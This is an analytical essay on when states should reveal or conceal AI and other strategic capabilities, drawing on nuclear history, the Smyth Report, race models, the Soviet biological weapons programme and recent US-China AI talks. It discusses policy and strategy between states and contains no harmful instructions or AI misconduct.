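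Green and Long's theory can be reduced to one comparison. A state should reveal a capability if the political gain is greater than

p × V × d

where p is the chance that the state will ever use the capability, V is its value in use, and d is the share of that value lost to countermeasures once the rival knows. Suppose p is 0.2, V is 100 and d is 0.5. The expected loss is 0.2 × 100 × 0.5, or 10, so the state should reveal the capability only for a political gain of more than 10. If it can hide the mechanism well enough to cut d to 0.1, the threshold falls to 2. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure political gain and military value on the same scale.

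The comparison omits several things that matter for AI:

- **Copying.** A rival that learns of a capability may build its own. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, debate this danger. If copying would cost the state another 15 points, the threshold in the example rises from 10 to 25.
- **Expiry.** A state loses little by revealing a secret that is about to run out. If there is a 60% chance that the rival will find the capability anyway before the state uses it, the original threshold falls from 10 to 4.
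- **Disbelief.** A rival may dismiss a claim that comes without proof, and the proof may give away the mechanism.
- **Lack of practice.** In a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody can train with it realistically.

For general AI research, copying is usually a bigger danger than countermeasures. Rivals have no way to counter a better training method, but they can adopt it, as several did after OpenAI announced o1. Hacking is closer to Green and Long's cases. If a model has found a flaw in a rival's power grid, the flaw becomes useless once the rival repairs it, so d is close to 1. The model can still find other flaws, and a government could reveal that general ability without naming any target.

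### Reassuring a rival

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear it. The United States wanted them to know that a rogue American officer could not easily start a war, and it wanted the same to be true of a rogue Soviet officer.

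The political scientist Jeffrey Ding finds that whether the United States shared nuclear safety technology with other countries depended largely on how complicated the technology was. In 1962, Soviet engineers needed only an explanation of the principle to design their own locks for nuclear weapons. More complex safety systems require tacit knowledge, which specialists pass on by working together. Because this may reveal something about the weapons, the specialists need to trust each other first. After the Cold War, American and Russian weapons scientists built that trust through visits and joint projects, and worked together for years on protecting nuclear material from theft.

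The United States was more cautious with China. The Clinton administration decided not to share the locks because officials feared that the technology would teach China too much about American warheads. Modern locks are built deep into the weapon, so it is difficult to explain the lock without explaining the weapon. The two countries still cooperated in less sensitive areas. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that these included nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security, and that China was a latecomer to all of them and eager to learn. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos laboratory when its scientists began meeting their Chinese counterparts in the 1990s. Those exchanges ended after American allegations of Chinese spying.

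Some contact continues. Experts met in July 2026 at the nuclear security centre that the two governments opened near Beijing in 2016. However, NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, writes that strategic competition has derailed the official talks.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example of the locks to AI. It recommends caution, because help that makes Chinese AI safer might also make it more capable. Sharing ways to manage risk and report accidents may be safer than sharing technical methods.

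The caution is justified, because safety and capability are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear weapons. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but RLHF, which grew out of research on making AI systems do what people want, also made language models far more useful to customers. A government could probably share a test for dangerous behaviour or a description of an accident without giving away much, but sharing a training method that makes a model more reliable would also help a rival build better products.

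### Giving defenders time

A state that finds a weakness in widely used technology may be exposed to it too. For years the NSA used a flaw in Windows to break into computers remotely. After someone stole its tools, the agency told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. The thieves published the tools a month later. In May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. Most of the victims had not installed the fix.

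In January 2020 the NSA reported another Windows flaw to Microsoft, one that let attackers forge the digital signatures computers use to recognise trusted software. No theft had prompted the report, and the NSA let Microsoft publicly credit the agency for the first time.

A state that first tells one company about a software flaw limits the disclosure only until the company issues a fix. Attackers can then compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, and attack anyone who is slow to update. A public warning to update quickly also alerts attackers, as the NSA's encryption notice of December 2026 did.

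### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government gave the press an account of how it had built the atomic bomb. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had been writing the account since 1944 at the request of General Groves, in an office with barred windows and an armed guard at the door. Princeton University Press soon published it as a book, which became a bestseller.

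Groves had hidden the Manhattan Project even from most of Congress, yet he supported publishing the Smyth Report. According to Wellerstein's *The Smyth Report* (2017), about half a million people had worked on the project, and Groves worried that they would give away one secret after another without a clear line between what they could and could not discuss. The government report let workers talk about anything it contained, and Groves's foreword threatened people who disclosed more with prosecution under the Espionage Act. Smyth had a different aim, writing in his preface that citizens bear the ultimate responsibility for national policy and can decide wisely only if they are informed.

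Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, agreed on what the report could include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to pass at least one of these tests:

- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from published research and the knowledge that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on the production of bombs.
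- Fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The last test is an early attempt to classify information by how soon a rival would rediscover it, and something similar might work for AI. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight modern chips to develop. A small team could presumably find many of them within a year, so a government would gain little by classifying those. It would need a separate rule for ideas that are easy to come up with but need large experiments to prove.

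Basic physics passed these tests easily. Smyth left out the work on how to set off the bomb, including implosion, along with the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. Readers got the impression that physicists had built the bomb almost alone. Elyse Graham calls the book "brilliantly misleading" for this reason in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, objects that Groves had openly said the book contained only what security allowed. Von Hippel has the better case, because an author who says he is leaving things out is not deceiving anyone about the omissions. Wellerstein adds that the book emphasized physics partly because of the security rules and partly because Smyth and most of the project's leaders were physicists.

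James Chadwick, the leading British scientist on the project, was alarmed when he read the manuscript, but Groves and his colleagues persuaded him. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, found the decision to publish very difficult. He wrote in his diary that Groves's support influenced him greatly (quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). President Truman made the final decision on 9 August.

Critics said at the time that the report would help the Soviet Union by showing which ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium had worked. Groves was willing to reveal this because he thought the newspapers would soon work it out. He may have underestimated how many dead ends the report would spare another country.

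The Soviets read the report closely. The first edition mentioned that waste products from fission had almost stopped the large American reactors by absorbing neutrons. Someone removed that sentence from the Princeton edition, which the Soviet translators mainly used, but it still appeared in the Russian translation. The translators had evidently compared the two editions, and the deletion may have drawn their attention to the problem.

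Even so, the report probably saved the Soviet Union little time. According to Shepherd Express' *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Michael Gordin thinks American publications gave a well-organised state a general blueprint but not enough to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs had already supplied a much more detailed description, and the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors. The report may have been most useful for checking what the spies had sent and for informing engineers who were not allowed to see stolen documents. A country without spies would have gained much more from it.

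### Can openness make a race more dangerous?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects more openness from AI developers to be mostly good in the short term. In the long term, he thinks openness about safety measures and an AI system's goals is plausibly good, but openness about code, science, and perhaps capabilities could make the competition closer just as AI becomes most powerful.

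A leading developer that publishes its research may lose the time it needs for safety work. If it is a year ahead and needs six months to make a new system safe, it can do the work and still finish first. If its publications have cut its lead to three months, it has to choose between safety and winning. However, openness also makes it less likely that one small group will control the technology.

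Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled this worry mathematically. Each team has a skill c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, also between 0 and 1, measures how much the teams dislike each other's success.

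Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's skill, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s, or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win itself, which is worth almost s − Δ. It will stay behind only if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to Δ ÷ e or 1, whichever is lower. A small lead or a bitter rivalry makes the race more dangerous. If the teams are complete enemies (e = 1) and the lead Δ is 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%.

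In this model, information raises the chance of disaster. Suppose e = 1 and each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average lead is then one third, so when the teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster averages 67%. When they know nothing, not even their own skill, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance is 50%. A team that can see exactly how far behind it is knows which precautions to drop to be sure of winning, while a team that cannot see its rival gains only a slightly better chance of winning for each precaution it drops.

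The result depends on strong assumptions: there is one winner, the higher score always wins, safety work never makes a system more useful, and the teams cannot negotiate. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the higher score always wins, so a small lead improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing victory. In this model, states that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and race harder. On balance, public information is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

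Both models therefore suggest that a government should think about the size of its lead before revealing it. News of a wide lead may persuade a rival to slow down, but a rival that expects to lose may also consider sabotage. News of a narrow lead may push both sides to cut corners.

A leader could also persuade a laggard to give up one dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models such a pact. When the prize for winning is large, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert it to weapons.

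The nuclear bargain shows the risk in sharing. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. Another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Shared knowledge that helps it catch up could remove that restraint.

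### Why release model weights?

An open-weight release is one of the largest disclosures an AI developer can make. The evidence for company motives behind Chinese releases is better than the evidence for state motives, though commentators often describe these releases as a national strategy.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a Chinese interview in July 2024 that the company lost little by publishing, that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that a company which shares attracts talented people. The same month, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open release would help make Llama an industry standard and keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed system. He added that open release did not hurt Meta's revenue, because the company did not make its money by selling access to models. Both men had an interest in sounding generous, but the motives they gave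 are selfish enough to be believable. According to Bostrom, companies also do open research partly to build the skill they need to understand and use other people's discoveries.

Governments have since stated their own motives for openness. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that open models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value", and it calls for leading open models "founded on American values". When OpenAI released two open-weight models the following month, Sam Altman said he hoped the world would build on American technology. China's State Council published a plan in August 2025 that calls for a thriving open-source community with international influence and encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work.

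These documents show that both governments want their countries' open models to spread, but not that either government caused a particular release. DeepSeek was publishing weights in 2023, before the Chinese government paid it much public attention, so Beijing seems to have adopted a practice that companies had already begun. Baidu keeps ERNIE 5.0 closed, which suggests that Beijing does not require companies to release their best models.

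Commercial reasons could explain why Chinese companies give models away. They are short of chips to serve customers abroad, and many foreign businesses do not want to send their data to China. Both problems shrink if customers run the model on their own machines. A company that is behind the frontier also gives away less when it publishes. This explanation is simpler than the stronger claim that China gives models away to destroy the profits of American companies. Free models probably do hold down what those companies can charge, but that is poor evidence that China planned it.

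In October 2026, Beijing proposed automatic licences for open releases, which is consistent with support that it could later withdraw. If a Chinese company took a clear lead and officials still let it publish its weights, the case for a deliberate national strategy would be much stronger. If the releases stopped at that point, it would look more likely that the motive had been commercial, or that the government had only ever wanted to share second-best models.

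## Why would a state pretend to collaborate?

The Smyth Report left out a great deal, but General Groves openly said so. A state that feigns collaboration withholds information and also lies about its intentions. It joins talks, signs an agreement or takes part in joint research while secretly planning to break its commitments. If its rivals believe it, they may slow down, share what they know or stop looking for a hidden project.

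| Form | What the state gains | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| It signs a limit and breaks it in secret | Rivals hold back while it goes ahead | The Soviet biological weapons programme after 1972 |
| It shares stale results to get fresh ones | Current knowledge for knowledge that has lost its value | A wartime spying trick: in 1942 a British double agent sent Germany a true warning of the Allied landings in North Africa, timed to arrive too late |
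| It prolongs talks to buy time | Months or years without sanctions or attacks | Iran's chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, said that calm during talks with European governments had helped Iran finish a uranium plant at Isfahan |
| It joins a shared body to learn what others know | Access to people, sites and documents | In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications |

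Honest states can behave much like states that are pretending to collaborate. They may also negotiate slowly, share their older results first, send well-informed people to meetings and bargain for selfish reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage as the three purposes of arms control negotiations, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's work on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A state that seeks an advantage and then keeps the agreement is not pretending to collaborate.

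### Why promises do not settle doubts

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when a deal would spare both the losses of war. One of his answers is that each state has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it.

Suppose one state has an 80% chance of winning a war, and fighting would leave each side with losses worth a tenth of what they are fighting over. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 70% and 90% is then better for both than war. The weaker state could demand a larger share if it had a secret weapon that improved its chances. But it would also gain from claiming to have one when it didn't, so the stronger state has little reason to believe the claim.

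A promise to obey a limit on AI has the same problem. If a government thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival is honest, and both an honest and a deceitful rival would sign, then the chance after the signature is

(0.7 × 1) ÷ (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 70%

The signature has told the government nothing about whether its rival is honest.

Fearon's other answer is that states may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. A state might sign sincerely while it is behind and break the agreement once it gets ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay that applies Fearon's theory, treats this as the greater danger in the run-up to superintelligence. Even perfect proof of a rival's present intentions would not remove this danger.

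### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and the Soviet Union was one of its three official sponsors. The treaty bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents that they cannot justify for peaceful purposes. It does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

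The Soviet government expanded its weapons programme instead of ending it. Soviet biologists had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and around 1973 the government created Biopreparat to develop them. Biopreparat was officially part of the civilian drug industry, and it did make vaccines. It also worked on smallpox as a weapon and on antibiotic-resistant strains of plague. By the 1980s it employed more than 30,000 people, according to its former deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov.

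Soviet leaders seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret US programme. If he is right, those reports helped to cause the Soviet Union's much larger deception.

An accident nearly exposed the programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the contaminated-meat explanation in the United States, where several experts found it plausible.

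In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He was the first insider known to have given the West a detailed account of the programme. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The Soviet hosts had cleaned up beforehand and obstructed the experts, who still left convinced that the programme was real. Alibekov moved to the United States in 1992 and described it in much greater detail. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and ordered an end to the weapons work. American scientists later found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

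Outsiders therefore had no proof of the secret for about seventeen years after the signing. If 30,000 people had worked at Biopreparat for the fifteen years before Pasechnik defected, his defection would be one in 450,000 person-years, or about two per million people per year. The true rate among people who knew the secret was higher, since the staff was smaller at first and many saw only their own part of the work. But it was almost certainly far below the one in a thousand assumed earlier for an AI laboratory.

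Most Soviet diplomats who defended their country's record probably did not know about the programme either. A government can therefore deceive its rivals through negotiators who believe what they say.

Several conditions helped the Soviet Union hide its programme, and only some of them hold for frontier AI:

| Condition | Soviet biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian work look alike | Vaccine plants could also grow germs for weapons | Holds: the same chips and code serve both |
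| Nobody inspects | The treaty had no inspectors | Holds for now |
| The sites are inconspicuous | Laboratories and fermenters fitted inside ordinary factories | Holds for small experiments, but not for the largest training runs |
| Staff cannot easily leave | Citizens needed permission to travel abroad | Holds partly in China, hardly at all in the United States |
| The product can stay hidden | Weapons could sit in storage | Holds partly: a developer can keep a model internal, but loses the revenue from selling it |

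China's reported travel limits would reduce the chance of another escape like Pasechnik's, which happened during a trip abroad. The limits aren't evidence of a secret project, because Beijing has an obvious commercial reason to keep its engineers at home.

### When a gesture is credible

A state can still show that it is honest by doing something that would leave a deceitful state worse off, even if it were believed. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to either kind of state, and that a gesture sets an honest state back by 4 and a deceitful one by 14. The honest state gains 6 overall, while the deceitful one would lose 4. Only the honest state makes the gesture, so rivals who see it can believe that state.

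A state might show that it is collaborating sincerely by letting foreign inspectors choose at short notice which data centres to enter. An honest state would lose some privacy, but a deceitful one might also lose its hidden project. Agreeing to hold talks proves very little, because both kinds of state can do it about equally easily. Releasing an old model's weights is equally weak evidence of what a state is doing with its newer ones.

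A gesture works only if the value of being believed lies between the two costs, in this case between 4 and 14. If a deceitful state thought it could persuade its rivals to abandon superintelligence, being believed might be worth 20 to it. After subtracting its cost of 14, it would still gain 6, so it would make the gesture too. A gesture that convinces rivals in an ordinary trade dispute may therefore fail when the stakes are highest.

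A deceitful state can also reduce what it loses by letting inspectors in. The Soviet hosts did this in 1991 when they cleaned their laboratories before the visitors arrived. If preparation cut that loss from 14 to 8, the state would gain 2 overall by inviting the inspectors.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspectors could respond by looking more closely, but this also puts an honest state's security at greater risk. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) consider this tradeoff the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If one side must see more than the other can safely show, no agreement is possible, even between two honest states.

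Suppose stricter inspections raise the honest state's cost in the example from 4 to 12. The honest state will then refuse inspections too, so rivals can't treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention ran into this difficulty when they tried to add inspections. They spent years negotiating a system after the Soviet programme came to light, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

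Inspectors may also have other uses for what they see. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar by Jane Vaynman, warns that monitoring can reveal other capabilities or military targets. A list of data centres would help inspectors verify an AI treaty, but it could also help a government sabotage a rival's project. Inspectors who read training code to look for a banned method would also learn every permitted method in it.

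*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that cooperation over a technology depends on how easily outsiders can tell its civilian uses from its military ones, and how closely it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Both make cooperation over AI difficult. An inspector would need to look closely to distinguish a weapons project from a commercial one, and would learn a great deal about ordinary business in the process.

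### What rivals could work on together

Some kinds of joint work expose less than others. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped the two governments agree on how to verify limits on testing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for comparable opportunities in AI. It considers four dangers: that cooperation makes AI more capable everywhere, that it helps a rival catch up, that it reveals other sensitive information, and that it gives a partner the chance to do harm.

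| Area | Safer work to share | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Methods for confirming a claim, such as how much compute a training run used | A hidden backdoor could let a state feign compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, and rules on what to report | A state may push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | Shared chips and tools can also help build harmful systems |
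| Evaluation | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests of hacking ability can reveal secrets, and techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluation. Verification research mostly confirms facts that the parties have declared, and protocols mostly write down what everyone knows. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws, to guard against backdoors. But an open design would not show that a state had declared all its data centres.

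The ratings are expert judgements about risk and do not compare benefits. Agreeing on what counts as an incident is safe partly because it gives each side little. A deceitful state would also have little reason to pretend to collaborate on it, because it would learn almost nothing worth stealing.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official contact on AI between the two governments has grown quickly in 2026 after a long pause:

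- In May 2024 officials met in Geneva. The talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese preferred broader ones, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). That November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue.
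- In September the two sides discussed AI during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling it the first such dialogue under their trade mechanism. The presidents then agreed on an AI safety channel at the White House, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that the White House expected a separate dialogue to meet by November.
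- In November the presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The channel is for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, which is the safer kind of cooperation. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could be riskier, depending on how much detail they share.

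The public accounts do not explain how either government would check the military promise. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a person approved an attack or a machine launched it. But both governments have their own reasons to keep soldiers in command of their weapons, and a state gains little by pretending to accept a rule it would follow anyway.

### Accusations of bad faith

Each government suspects the other of using safety talks for other purposes. American officials allege that China sends spies to unofficial meetings between academics and retired officials, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Former US negotiators also complain that Chinese delegates repeat prepared talking points and may lack the authority to negotiate.

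Chinese officials worry that talk of safety is a pretext for preserving America's lead. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, that the talks could become another attempt to contain China. Beijing found support for this view in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown. His essay also said the United States should slow China's progress, including by keeping its restrictions on chip sales, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

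Former American officials told Chow (2026), for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks are valuable because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States. Using the talks to gather information is feigned collaboration only if a government has no intention of cooperating in return, and neither side has shown that this is true of the other.

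There is no publicly proven case of a state pretending to collaborate on AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agreements are recent and contain few obligations that a state could break, and the Soviet case suggests that proof can take many years to appear.

### The price of being caught

A state can expect to benefit from cheating if the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose the gain is 10, the penalty is 30 and the chance of being caught is 20%. The expected penalty is 6, so the state cheats. If better intelligence doubles the chance to 40%, the expected penalty rises to 12 and the state can no longer expect to benefit from cheating.

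The Soviet Union faced surprisingly few consequences at first. Western leaders kept Pasechnik's account private because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while he was ending the Cold War. The long-term consequences were more serious. Russia agreed in 1992 to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years and the main military sites never opened. More than thirty years after Yeltsin's admission, the US State Department was still accusing Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

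A state caught cheating on an AI agreement could lose access to foreign chips, researchers and customers. Its rivals might abandon their own restraint, or sabotage its data centres. It would also struggle to convince others of its later promises, even true ones. In the earlier example, if its rivals' trust fell from 70% to 10%, it would have to accept far more intrusive inspections to regain that trust, and might have to reveal the research it had cheated to protect.

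These penalties deter a state only if it expects them to arrive in time. Seventeen years is a long time in AI, where the leading country may be less than a year ahead. A government that believed a few months of secret work would give it a decisive advantage might not care what its rivals discovered afterwards.
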